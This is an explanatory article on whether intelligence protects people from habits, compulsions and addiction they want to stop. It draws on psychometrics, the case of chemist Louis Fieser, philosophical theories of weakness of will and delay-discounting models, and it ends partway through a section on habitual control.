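# Does intelligence protect people from habits and compulsions they want to stop?

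## What it would mean for intelligence to protect someone

Intelligence is the general mental ability that IQ tests measure. Many highly intelligent people drink, smoke, scroll or put off work while believing that they should stop, and psychologists, epidemiologists and philosophers have studied whether intelligence offers any protection. Philosophers call this puzzling behaviour akrasia when a person acts freely and intentionally against their own judgement of what is best. More recently, researchers have studied a similar question about artificial intelligence, which is whether able people who get wrong advice from an AI system notice the error and rely on their own reasoning instead.

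Louis Fieser, an organic chemist at Harvard, is a well-documented case. In 1963 the US Surgeon General appointed him to a committee on smoking and health. *Louis Frederick Fieser* (1994), Gates's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, records that he was the only chemist among its ten members. In 1929 he had made a compound that later induced cancer in mice and was the first known pure carcinogen, according to Costa's encyclopedia entry *Fieser, Louis Frederick*. The committee concluded in 1964 that smoking is a major cause of lung cancer. Fieser smoked three to four packs a day while he served on it. He said afterwards that he had been "fully convinced by the evidence" but had "invoked all the usual excuses", as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Cancer Prompts Fieser Decision To Quit Smoking* (1965). He quit only when doctors found a tumour in his own lung, and he wrote to the other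 members that his case seemed to him "more convincing than any statistics".

Fieser's case is ambiguous because he did not say that he had wanted to stop during those years. He may have concluded that he should stop and smoked anyway, or his excuses may have kept him from applying to himself what he was sure was true of smokers in general. Intelligence might help with one of these failures but not the other.

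### The terms and how researchers measure them

Most experts accept a definition of intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly, write Warne, Golightly and Black (2022) in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*. There is also a statistical definition. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and a single general factor, called *g*, captures roughly half of the variation in scores across a set of tasks. It hardly matters which tasks: the factors from different test batteries often correlate at 0.95 or higher. An IQ score is an estimate of this common factor. Test makers scale it so that the population average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. About two thirds of people then fall between 85 and 115, and about one in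 six scores above 115. The Wechsler scales, now in a fifth edition for adults, have been the most popular IQ tests for more than half a century, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*

Fluid intelligence is the part of this ability that people use to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. In a typical test, people see a grid of shapes with one missing and choose the shape that completes the pattern. Psychologists contrast it with crystallized intelligence, the knowledge a person has built up, such as what Fieser knew about carcinogens. They test crystallized intelligence with vocabulary or general knowledge questions.

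Need for cognition is a disposition and not an ability. It is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, and researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". It is easy to assume that people who like thinking are the people who are good at it. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, pooled studies covering more than 25,000 people and found only a weak link with fluid intelligence. (They combined need for cognition with a near-identical trait.)

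Self-control is the capacity to act on a longer-term aim when something else is more tempting now. Besides resisting temptation, Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, count starting a disliked task and persisting with it, so procrastination can also be a self-control problem. The common measure is a questionnaire with items like "I am good at resisting temptation". Finding that people with high scores give in less often is therefore partly circular, because they were already asked about resisting temptation in the questionnaire. Phone prompts record temptations closer to when they happen. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026), participants answered eight prompts a day for a week, saying whether they had felt a desire in the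 past hour, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they tried to resist and whether they gave in.

Conscientiousness is the broader personality trait of being orderly, diligent and self-disciplined. Psychologists also measure it by questionnaire, sometimes questioning people who know the person as well. It overlaps heavily with questionnaire measures of self-control, so a study that finds an effect of one has often found an effect of the other.

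A habit is a learned response that a cue sets off, and it can continue after the person no longer wants the result. A smoker, for example, reaches for a cigarette with the morning coffee before thinking about it. To study habits in the laboratory, experimenters train people to make a response for a reward, then make the reward worthless and see whether the response continues. Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly use the Self-Report Habit Index, a set of twelve statements about a behaviour. Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012), in *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, tested a shorter version that keeps only the items on automaticity. Both versions require people to report on something they do without much awareness. Gardner and Tang (2013), in *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, had twenty students think aloud while answering such questions and found problems in 10% of the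 responses. Some students doubted that they could tell how automatic their own behaviour was.

A compulsion is repeated behaviour that a person feels driven to continue despite harm or a wish to stop. In *Defining Compulsive Behavior*, Luigjes, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2019) compared nine definitions from psychiatry and settled on three conditions: the act is repetitive, the person feels they have to do it, and the person is aware that it does not fit their overall goal. On this definition, someone who loses a job through drug use, but feels able to stop and willingly took the risk, is not acting compulsively. Clinicians rate compulsions by interview, but researchers can also track them as they happen. In *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity*, Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues (2026) asked 179 people who compulsively checked their phones, binge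 ate, or cleaned and checked things to report three times a day for six weeks. A felt urge was the strongest correlate of the compulsions, with a link about three times as strong as that of distressing thoughts.

Addiction means continuing to use a substance or engage in another rewarding behaviour, with impaired control, despite serious harm. People often start for pleasure, and Luigjes and colleagues describe addiction as becoming more compulsive in its later stages. For drinking, the diagnosis is alcohol use disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's manual lists eleven signs, including drinking more than intended and failing to cut down, and two within a year are enough for a diagnosis. The diagnosis therefore includes many people with mild problems, whereas hospital records mostly show people whose problems were bad enough to bring them there.

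### Judging, arranging and acting

Intelligence could help a person form the right judgement, arrange their circumstances in advance, and act on that judgement when tempted.

Forming the judgement means weighing the evidence and then applying it to oneself. Reasoning ability should help people weigh the evidence. It is less clear that it helps them apply the evidence to themselves, since they can also use it to come up with good excuses.

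Arranging circumstances means preventing a temptation or weakening it in advance. Duckworth, Gendler and Gross give the example of a student who goes to the library without a phone in *Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (2016). They argue that stepping in early may work especially well because impulses tend to grow. Intelligence looks useful here because this kind of self-control consists largely of foresight and planning.

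A person who has not avoided the situation, and is now being offered a cigarette, has to hold back an impulse already under way. *Unraveling the Relationship Between Trait Self-Control and Subjective Well-Being* says this depends on mental capacity, such as working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind), and on the motivation to use it. Intelligence might therefore help, because people with higher IQs tend to have more working memory. Teckentrup and colleagues also found a little evidence from daily life, where people reported more compulsive behaviour at times when their mental processing was slower, judging by how quickly they answered the prompts. But the association was small, far weaker than the one with urges, and because it compares each person with themselves at different times, it does not show that people who think faster have fewer compulsions than others.

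A gap between what people judge best and what they do is normal. Across many areas of life, people carry out only about half of what they intend, according to research cited in *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* (Seffen, König and Dohle, 2026). Psychologists call this the intention–behaviour gap. The paper's own trial tested whether arranging a situation in advance works better than resisting temptation in the moment. It recruited 156 German students who ate meat at least four times a week and wanted to eat less. For three weeks, a phone app sent some of them daily tips on arranging their situation, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes. Others got tips for the moment of temptation, both kinds on alternate days, or no tips. Meat per meal fell by about 19 grams with the arranging tips, 14 grams with the in-the-moment tips and 17 grams with none, but these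 differences were too uncertain to count as real. All the students kept a daily meat diary, which may have caused much of the reduction and hidden some benefit of the tips. Still, the main outcome did not support the idea that acting early works better.

Every participant in that trial already wanted to change, so it doesn't show how people come to want to. Most research on intelligence also covers only part of the process. A reasoning test without temptation measures only judgement. An experiment that tempts people with a reward after they have stated a preference tests whether they act on that preference. Records of who later develops an addiction cover the whole process, but they don't show at which point more intelligent people fared better, and the reason may be a richer family or a safer neighbourhood rather than intelligence.

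### Rarer, absent or easier to escape

"Intelligence protects people" can mean that intelligent people are less often affected, that they are immune, or that intelligence helps someone who already has a habit or compulsion they want to stop. People switch between these meanings in conversation, but the evidence for each is different.

Showing that intelligent people are affected less often requires comparing rates in large groups, and a single case is weak evidence either way. But one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that intelligence makes people immune. Hardly any researcher defends that claim, though people seem to assume it when they are surprised that a brilliant colleague has a drinking problem. Fieser's case counts against immunity but doesn't show whether intelligent people are affected less often.

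Testing whether intelligence helps people stop a habit or compulsion requires a study that starts with people who already have one and tracks who stops. A lower rate of new cases among more intelligent people wouldn't show this, because intelligence could work like a vaccine that prevents most infections but doesn't help patients who already have the disease. For instance, it could make people less likely to start smoking at fifteen but no more likely to quit at forty. It could also help people quit without making them less likely to start.

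### Reading the numbers

Studies in this field report their results in four main ways.

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two things go together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Schweitzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between enjoying thought and fluid intelligence. A person one standard deviation above average in enjoying thought would therefore be expected to be 0.18 standard deviations above average in fluid intelligence, which is a score of about 103 on an IQ-type scale. Of the people in the upper half on one trait, about 56 in 100 would be in the upper half on the other, compared with 50 by chance. In the same analysis, the correlation between enjoying thought and inhibition, the ability to hold back an automatic response in a laboratory task, was 0.04, which is close to zero.

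The standardised difference, *d*, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If one group averages 3.4 on a self-control questionnaire and another averages 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.6, then *d* is 0.5, which researchers usually call medium. A random person from the first group would score higher than a random person from the second about 64 times in 100.

An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of times something happens for each time it does not. It is easy to mistake for a ratio of percentages, but the two are close only when the event is rare. In the meat trial, Seffen and colleagues report that the odds of a meat-free meal were 1.99 times as high a month after the tips ended as at the start. For a typical participant, their estimates imply a rise from about 59 to about 74 meat-free meals in 100, which is an increase of about a quarter rather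 than a doubling.

A hazard ratio compares how fast something happens in two groups, counting only people to whom it has not happened yet. If 10 in every 1,000 people without a drinking problem develop one each year in the first group, and 5 in every 1,000 do in the second, the hazard ratio for the second group compared with the first is 0.5. If those rates hold for thirty years, about 26% of the first group and 14% of the second will have developed a drinking problem.

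These figures don't give the number of intelligent people in trouble, which depends on the underlying rates. Suppose that in a city of 100,000 adults, a high IQ halves the risk of ever developing alcohol use disorder, from 10% to 5%, and that 40% of those affected recover within ten years, whatever their IQ.

| Invented city | IQ above 115 | IQ of 115 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 16,000 | 84,000 |
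| Ever affected | 800 (5%) | 8,400 (10%) |
| Never affected | 15,200 | 75,600 |
| Recover within ten years | 320 (40% of those affected) | 3,360 (40% of those affected) |

The odds ratio here is 0.47, which would be a striking result in a real study. Yet 800 people with high IQs still have the problem, and a hospital with 2,000 high-IQ staff should expect about 100 cases among them. IQ is also a poor predictor of whether any one person in this city will have the problem, since the great majority of people above and below the IQ cutoff never do. For the 800 who do, a high IQ makes no difference to their chance of stopping.

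## Philosophical accounts of acting against one's own judgement

Some philosophers have denied that anyone freely acts against their own judgement of what is best. If they are right, every apparent case is either a mistake or a loss of control, and better reasoning should prevent the mistakes. Most philosophers now accept that people do act this way, according to Tappolet's encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will*. But they disagree about what goes wrong, and therefore about whether more intelligence would help.

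### Bad choices as bad measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. Lamb, 1924), Socrates gives the classic denial that people can act against their own judgement. He suggests that anyone who has learned what is good and bad will act on that knowledge, and that intelligence is "a sufficient succor for mankind". Most people, he observes, think instead that a person can know what is best and still do something else, because passion, pleasure or fear drags knowledge about like a slave.

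Socrates' argument assumes that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. Heavy drinking is then bad only because it leads to illness and poverty, which are painful and prevent other pleasures. People might say that a man did something he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him. But if pleasure is the same thing as the good, this means that he did something he knew was bad because the good overcame him, which Socrates finds ridiculous. Socrates concludes that the man must have accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. He thinks nobody would do that if they saw both amounts clearly, so the man must have misjudged them.

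Socrates argues that people misjudge pleasures and pains because nearer ones seem larger, just as nearby objects do. Tonight's pleasure therefore looks larger than next year's pain. Someone who had mastered an "art of measurement" would correct for the distance and no longer be misled by the appearance. Plato has him conclude that giving in to pleasure is simply ignorance, and that no one willingly pursues what they believe to be bad.

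If this is right, a good enough measurer is immune. The skill Socrates has in mind is not what an IQ test measures, but reasoning ability should make it easier to learn. The argument depends heavily on its assumption about pleasure, though. If health or keeping a promise is good in some way other than being pleasant, a man who gives in to pleasure is not just trading a large amount of something for a small amount of the same thing. And even someone who accepts the assumption can doubt that measuring makes the appearance harmless. A straight stick half under water goes on looking bent to people who know that it is straight. John Stuart Mill, who also thought that pleasure was the only good, wrote that people often choose the nearer pleasure although they know it is worth less. (Economists and psychologists have since modelled how a nearby reward can reverse a preference.)

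The twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion without the assumption about pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, he held that to judge that I ought to do something is to answer the question of what to do, and that the answer amounts to a command to myself. Sincerely accepting a command means obeying it if I can. So a man who says he ought to stop drinking but doesn't is either unable to stop or means only that other people would say he ought to. Intelligence could help in the second case, by convincing him that those people are right, but not in the first.

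Many cases seem to fit neither description. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, imagined taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there was only one for each guest. He might be going against his principles, but he doesn't snatch at the food or lose control. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote.

### Having knowledge without using it

Aristotle thought that Socrates' view plainly contradicted the observed facts, since people who give in to temptation do not think beforehand that they should. He therefore asks, in Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, whether people who lack self-control act knowingly, and in what sense. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control*, calls this the first and perhaps the most important of Aristotle's puzzles on the subject.

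Aristotle argues that a person can have knowledge without using it. In his account, reasoning about what to do combines a general belief with a belief about the case at hand. Someone may believe both that they should not eat sweet things and that sweet things are pleasant. If they see that something is sweet and have an appetite for it, the appetite moves them to eat it, and they do not apply their belief that they shouldn't. Fieser may be an example, if his excuses kept him from connecting what he knew about smoking with the cigarette in his hand.

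Aristotle compares people who act against their own judgement to someone who is asleep, mad or drunk. A drunk man can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles without taking in what they mean. Saying "I know I shouldn't" while pouring another glass is therefore little proof that a person knows it. New students can also repeat a subject's phrases before they understand it, because knowledge takes time to become part of a person. Aristotle says the knowledge comes back in the same way that a person wakes or sobers up, and he leaves it to natural scientists to explain how. He concedes that Socrates was partly right, since desire overpowers a person's grasp of the particular case and leaves their general knowledge intact.

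Aristotle also thinks that people fail in two ways. Weak people deliberate and reach a conclusion, but abandon it because of their emotions. Impetuous people do not deliberate at all. He says that "keen" people are especially likely to be impetuous, because they are too quick to wait for the argument. An older translation calls them "people of quick sensibility", which suggests quick feelings more than quick thinking.

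Reasoning ability has more to offer impetuous people than weak ones. Aristotle says that people who see a temptation coming and rouse themselves in advance can resist it, which takes foresight. Someone who overindulges on principle could change their mind, but a weak person has already done the reasoning and reached the right opinion, so persuading them seems pointless. Aristotle quotes a proverb about this: "If water is choking you, what will you wash it down with?" But he later says that weak people's remorse makes them more curable than people who overindulge on principle. He also thinks impetuous people are easier to cure than weak ones, and that a lack of self-control is easier to cure when it comes from habit than when it comes from nature.

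Aristotle says explicitly that cleverness does not protect people from acting against their own judgement. Cleverness is skill at working out how to reach a goal, and a clever person can still lack self-control. Aristotle compares such a person to a city that passes good laws but doesn't use them. Prudence does protect people completely, but only because Aristotle defines it to include being able to do what one knows is right. IQ tests come much closer to measuring cleverness than prudence.

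### Judging, all things considered

Aristotle's explanation works best where the person's mind is clouded. Donald Davidson, in his 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?", was certain that people also act against a clear and steady judgement without compulsion. He thought such cases need not involve pleasure or immorality. In his example, a man has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that on balance he would do better to stay where he is, since his teeth are strong and getting up may spoil his sleep. He gets up and brushes them anyway, because he still feels that he ought to.

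By Davidson's definition, a person acts akratically if they do something intentionally while believing that they could do something else and judging that, all things considered, the other thing would be better. The trouble is that he found three principles convincing that do not seem to fit together:

1. If a person wants to do A more than B, and believes they are free to do either, they will do A intentionally if they do either intentionally.
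2. If a person judges that it would be better to do A than B, they want to do A more than B.
3. People sometimes act akratically.

The first two principles imply that someone who judges A better than B, and thinks they are free to do A, will never intentionally do B. This seems to contradict the third principle.

Davidson's solution starts from weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely and a red sky at night makes it unlikely, and a forecaster may see both on the same evening. The two judgements don't contradict each other, because each is relative to one piece of evidence. Even a judgement based on all the evidence is relative to that evidence, so the forecaster has to take a further step to conclude that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a detective who thinks the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that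 he did it.

Davidson thinks that practical reasoning works in the same way. "Given everything I know, it would be better to stop drinking" is a conditional judgement. "It would be better to stop drinking" is an unconditional one, and people act on unconditional judgements. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the essay include the word "unconditional" in the second principle to make this explicit. An akratic drinker judges that, all things considered, stopping would be better, but judges unconditionally that another drink would be better, so he drinks. The two judgements do not contradict each other, and all three principles can be true. But the drinker is irrational because he breaks Davidson's principle of continence, which is to do whatever one judges best given all the available relevant reasons.

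This explains someone who weighs everything up and stops short of the conclusion. It is less convincing when someone seems to reach the conclusion and still acts against it, as in an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Sam is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he doesn't. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. On Davidson's theory, Sam cannot have reached an unconditional judgement in favour of abstaining, because then he would abstain. According to Tappolet, Bratman and Robert Audi both objected that the theory therefore leaves out the most troubling kind of akrasia. Someone defending Davidson could reply that Sam is wrong about his own judgement, but the only evidence for this is that he drinks, which is what the theory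 is supposed to explain.

Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, explains Sam's drinking by denying that people always want most what they judge best. A person can want something more than they think it merits, for example because the reward is close at hand. His critics reply that someone whose wants differ so much from their judgement may not be acting freely, in which case Sam's drinking would look more like compulsion.

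Neither Davidson nor Mele gives much reason to expect that intelligence will stop people from acting against their own judgement. The drinker has already weighed the reasons correctly, so weighing them better would not change what he does next. Davidson thought that people have to acquire the habit of following the principle of continence, much as they become brave or chaste. People with higher IQs might break the principle less often, but that is an empirical question.

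Following one's own judgement is not always good. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who keeps concluding that she should stay in her programme. Emily discounts her growing restlessness and sadness, although these are signs that the career does not suit her. She eventually quits on impulse, against her judgement, and Arpaly argues that she acts rationally. Better reasoning might have led Emily to the right conclusion sooner, but more resolve in sticking to her conclusions would have kept her in the wrong career.

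### Giving up a resolution

Richard Holton, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that ordinary weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily, rather than acting against a judgement one still holds. He defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires the person expects to have later. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* quotes his definition of weakness of will as the "unreasonable revision" of a resolution in response to those desires. Someone who expects to feel lazy on Tuesday might resolve on Monday to run the next day. They are weak-willed if they then stay at home because they feel lazy, but not if they stay at home because they have broken a leg. Dodd's *Weakness of will as intention-violation* notes that Holton counts only changes of intention that the person should not have made.

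Holton thinks that temptation typically changes a person's judgement. By the time someone who resolved not to drink pours a drink, they have decided that one won't hurt tonight. They are then doing what they think best, so they are not acting against their own judgement, even though they may agree the next morning that they should have kept their resolution. Holton's remedy is to form two intentions together, one to abstain and one not to let temptation change the first. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the second intention just as easily as the first.

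Mele replied that ordinary people also call it weakness of will when someone acts against their better judgement, and he ran surveys to support this. Holton and Joshua May then examined his studies and ran their own experiments. In *What in the world is weakness of will?* they conclude that neither Mele nor Holton had been quite right. They suggest that people have no strict definition, and that several factors affect whether they apply the term. The surveys can show only what people mean by the phrase, not how often people who give in have changed their minds and how often they are like Sam.

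A person whose judgement shifts is still reasoning when they fail, so intelligence matters a good deal here. Better reasoning could help them notice that "tonight is a special occasion" is the excuse they made the resolution to guard against, or it could help them come up with a more convincing excuse. Psychologists have tested whether intelligent people reason less self-servingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison McIntyre argues that if akrasia is always irrational and changing one's mind is not, people have a perverse incentive to rationalise. She thinks that someone who gives in but stays clear-headed about their reasons usually does better than someone who persuades themselves that giving in is right. An intelligent person who never seems to act against their own judgement may therefore just be good at revising it.

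### Addicts who want to stop

In his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", Harry Frankfurt imagines an unwilling addict, who hates his addiction and struggles against it. The man has not talked himself into taking the drug. He wants both to take it and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls a want about which desire should win a second-order volition. When the craving wins, the man feels that a force other than himself has moved him, and Frankfurt says that he does not take the drug of his own free will. A willing addict, who is glad of the craving, may take the same drug just as often.

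The unwilling addict's drug-taking comes close to compulsion as Luigjes and colleagues define it. Philosophers disagree about whether such people could have resisted. Gary Watson argued that even ordinary weak-willed people cannot. As Tappolet explains his reasoning, if a person could have resisted a drink but chose not to, or thought it wasn't worth the effort, they had changed their judgement. If they misjudged how much effort it would take, they made a different kind of mistake from weakness of will. Watson concludes that weak-willed people are unable to resist. In his view, they differ from compulsive people because normal self-control would have been enough for them to resist, and they are to blame for not having developed it. Michael Smith replies that weak-willed people have the capacity to bring their desires into line with their judgement but fail to use it, whereas compulsive people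 lack it. Smith must then explain why weak-willed people don't use it.

The same disagreement appears in recent work on addiction. Nick Heather, an addiction researcher, argues that addiction is a special kind of akrasia in which people consistently act against both their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden, a philosopher, thinks this misdescribes addicts, because many of them try to abstain with an effort that would normally be enough to succeed at a task, and they may go on taking a drug out of habit when they no longer enjoy it. August Gorman builds on another idea of Watson's, that people acting compulsively want to get rid of a desire, whereas people normally want to satisfy it. According to Douban's summary of his book, Holton also treats addiction as different from ordinary temptation, because it disconnects what people desire from what they judge best without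 changing the judgement. Heather and Henden could each be right about some addicts, especially if addiction becomes more compulsive in its later stages.

On any of these views, the unwilling addict has already reached the right judgement and wants to act on the right desire. Intelligence might still help him arrange his life so that he rarely comes across the drug. For example, he may be able to give his money to his sister on payday even if he can't resist a drug in his hand. Federico Burdman argues that an account of self-control has to include such outside supports, along with help from other people.

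### Believing against the evidence

If people can act against their own judgement, perhaps they can also believe against it. Sophie Horowitz, a philosopher of knowledge, describes epistemic akrasia as believing something while also believing that the evidence does not support it. For example, a smoker might be certain he will be fine while admitting he has no good reason to think so.

Some philosophers who think akratic action is possible say that akratic belief is not. David Owens argues that it would require people to form beliefs freely and deliberately, which they can't do. Jonathan Adler's argument rests on a difference between beliefs and desires. Someone who decides against a cigarette can still want it just as much, but two beliefs that can't both be true weaken each other, so a person who sees decisive evidence against a belief can't keep holding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia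 of Philosophy, other philosophers have disputed Adler's argument.

Philosophers also dispute whether epistemic akrasia, if it exists, must be irrational. Daniel Greco thinks it involves a divided mind, as akratic action does. Those who think it can be rational appeal to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged the evidence. For example, a doctor on a night shift might correctly work out a dose, then learn that people as tired as she is usually get such calculations wrong. She may have good grounds for believing the dose is right and also for believing her evidence doesn't support it. Horowitz replies that this combination of beliefs is unstable.

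The smoker is the more relevant case here because he has no such excuse. If Adler is right, a smoker who reasons well about the evidence will at least believe he is in danger, whether or not he quits. But Samuel Kampa argues that obsessive-compulsive disorder is a real form of epistemic akrasia. Someone with the disorder might check the front door, agree that all the evidence shows it is locked, and still believe it is open. Greater intelligence might give them a better argument that the door is locked without changing their belief.

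## Models of how a known better option loses

Plato's Socrates thought that people choose badly because nearby pleasures look larger than they are. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist and behavioural economist, turned much the same idea into a formula. In *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, he writes that a small reward close at hand can seem larger than a bigger, later one, much as a nearby building can hide a taller one from someone walking towards them. Other researchers explain the same lapses by habit or by craving. How much intelligence should help depends on which of these explanations is right.

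### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

Delay discounting means valuing a reward less the longer one must wait for it. This is not a mistake in itself, since a person may die or change their mind before a distant reward arrives. What matters is the shape of the decline. Ainslie traces his formula to experiments in which animals pecked for delayed rewards, and pecked at rates inversely proportional to the delay. The value of a single delayed reward turned out to follow the same pattern, which gives a curve called a hyperbola:

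V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and V is what the reward is worth to the person now. k measures impatience, and a higher k means V falls faster as D grows. Suppose someone can have a smaller reward on one date or 100 units ten days later.

| Impatience and choice | When the person chooses | Value of smaller reward | Value of larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 per day, 50 or 100 units | 20 days ahead | 8.3 | 11.8 |
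| | Smaller reward at hand | 50 | 28.6 |
| k = 0.05 per day, 50 or 100 units | 20 days ahead | 25 | 40 |
| | Smaller reward at hand | 50 | 66.7 |
| k = 0.05 per day, 80 or 100 units | 30 days ahead | 32 | 33.3 |
| | Smaller reward at hand | 80 | 66.7 |

The impatient person in the first two rows sincerely prefers the 100 units until six days before the smaller reward is due, then switches, even though the rewards are the same and the person has learned nothing new about them. This preference reversal can't happen under exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same percentage every day. At 5% a day, 100 units due in ten days are worth about 60 today, or about 1.2 times as much as 50 units available today. That ratio stays the same if both rewards are delayed equally.

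Ainslie likes to demonstrate the effect by polling audiences. He told Aschwanden (2015), in *My Own Worst Enemy*, that many people raise their hands for $50 today over $100 in two years, but nobody prefers $50 in six years to $100 in eight. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Breakdown of Will* uses the example of the novelist John Cheever choosing between whiskey at noon and a productive evening or time with his daughter. On a hyperbolic curve, Cheever could sincerely prefer the productive evening while at breakfast, then just as sincerely prefer the whiskey when noon came.

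The formula has no term for intelligence, so intelligence can only matter through k or through what people do when they foresee a reversal. When the larger reward is ten days away, someone with a k of 0.25 will give in to any immediate reward worth more than 29% of it. With a k of 0.05, the immediate reward has to be worth more than 67%, so 50 units no longer tempt the more patient person, but 80 still do. A lower k reduces the range of temptations that can reverse a preference, but some remain at any k above zero. If intelligent people discount less steeply, as psychologists find on average, they should give in less often but still give in sometimes.

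A person's k also isn't fixed. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes an experiment on 30 smokers. The half who went without cigarettes for at least 13 hours then discounted both money and cigarettes more steeply than those who had smoked as usual. In another study, smokers discounted less steeply after only five days on a programme to cut down. People who are dependent on alcohol discount money more steeply than others (*d* is about 0.5), but these results suggest that some of the difference is an effect of addiction and not a cause. They also mean that a person may be more patient when making a plan than when carrying it out.

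### Why foresight favours commitment

Twenty days ahead, the impatient person values the larger reward at 11.8 and the smaller at 8.3. If they know that they will switch, it is worth giving up as much as 3.4 units of present value to put the smaller reward out of reach. Psychologists call this precommitment. Odysseus did something like it when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. The person has to act early, because with fewer than six days to go they would give up value to keep the smaller reward available.

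Someone who doesn't expect to switch to the smaller reward won't give anything up to prevent it, because they already prefer the larger one and assume they always will. The remedy therefore depends on predicting one's own behaviour, which is the model's best reason to expect intelligence to help. Someone who knows they discount delayed rewards steeply can do better than a moderate discounter who is unaware of it.

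The foresight may not have to be very sophisticated, though. Newall and Peacey's *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026) reports that some animals in Ainslie's experiments learned to commit themselves. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, human participants who could bind themselves to a larger reward that required effort or waiting often did so, and obtained more of the large rewards as a result. Newall and Peacey object that precommitment takes away flexibility when circumstances change. It is also hard to apply to problems like overeating, since nobody can commit to giving up food.

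Ainslie thinks ordinary willpower works without binding oneself in advance. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013), he argues that people steady their preferences by predicting their own behavior. A drinker who takes tonight's choice as a sign of what they will do on later nights is choosing for all those nights together. Suppose the person with a k of 0.25 chooses every ten days between 50 units now and 100 units ten days later. If they consider only today's choice, they strongly prefer the 50 units. But if today's choice settles the next nine as well, the ten larger rewards are worth 98.0 in total and the ten smaller ones 97.1, so they wait. With only nine choices in the series, they would still take the smaller reward. Reasoning ability might help someone see that tonight is part of a series, but it might also help them argue that tonight doesn't count.

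### Do people really reverse in this way?

People change their minds about temptations. The psychologists Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, then let them choose again when the week was up. They picked healthy snacks more often in advance than on the day.

It is much less clear that hyperbolic discounting is the reason. The direct test is to offer the same people the same sums of money at two different times. In an early test, Ainslie and a colleague asked people on a Monday to choose between a smaller sum due that Friday and a larger one due the following Monday, then asked them again on the Friday. The most common pattern was the one hyperbolic discounting predicts, a switch to the smaller sum once it was due, but a later study with a similar design found the opposite. In *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), people chose once several weeks ahead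 and again just before the smaller sum was due. The review reports that they switched to the smaller sum no more often than to the larger, even though their answers to a set of questions in one sitting had seemed to fit hyperbolic discounting.

The review's own explanation is that people fail to foresee how they will feel. For example, women asked about a month before giving birth preferred to avoid spinal anaesthesia, but many changed their minds during labour. Being in pain made the anaesthetic more valuable to them, which explains the change without a special discount curve. On this view, being good at predicting one's own cravings would help, but that may not be the same as being good at reasoning.

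Newall and Peacey offer a rival model that leaves more room for intelligence to help. They suppose that people discount rationally but have to imagine the future before they can value it, starting from the present and working forwards until their attention runs out. People give no weight to anything beyond that point. If a drink brings 5 units of pleasure tonight and 20 units of harm in a year, it looks like a gain of 5 to someone who thinks six months ahead and a loss of about 15 to someone who thinks two years ahead. Newall and Peacey cite a study in which people had to continue a story about a man thinking about his future. Heroin addicts' stories covered the next nine days on average, while those of similar people without an addiction covered the next 4.7 years.

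If this is right, thinking further ahead reduces every error of this kind, and people with more mental capacity should find it easier to do. Newall and Peacey haven't tested the model yet, and the story study can't show whether a short horizon leads to addiction or follows from it. Fieser's case is hard to reconcile with the model, since he spent his time on the smoking committee studying what cigarettes do to people decades later. But the model is about imagining one's own future, and he may have understood the statistics without picturing himself with a tumour.

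### Planning and habit

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain has two ways of choosing an action. In goal-directed, or model-based, control, it works out step by step where each action would lead and how much the person would value the result now. In habitual, or model-free, control, it looks up one stored number for each action. The number reflects how rewarding the action has been but doesn't include what the reward was. A smoker who lights up with the morning coffee may be using these stored numbers instead of comparing rewards.

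The usual rule for updating a stored value, which *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains in words, is to add a fraction of the surprise:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

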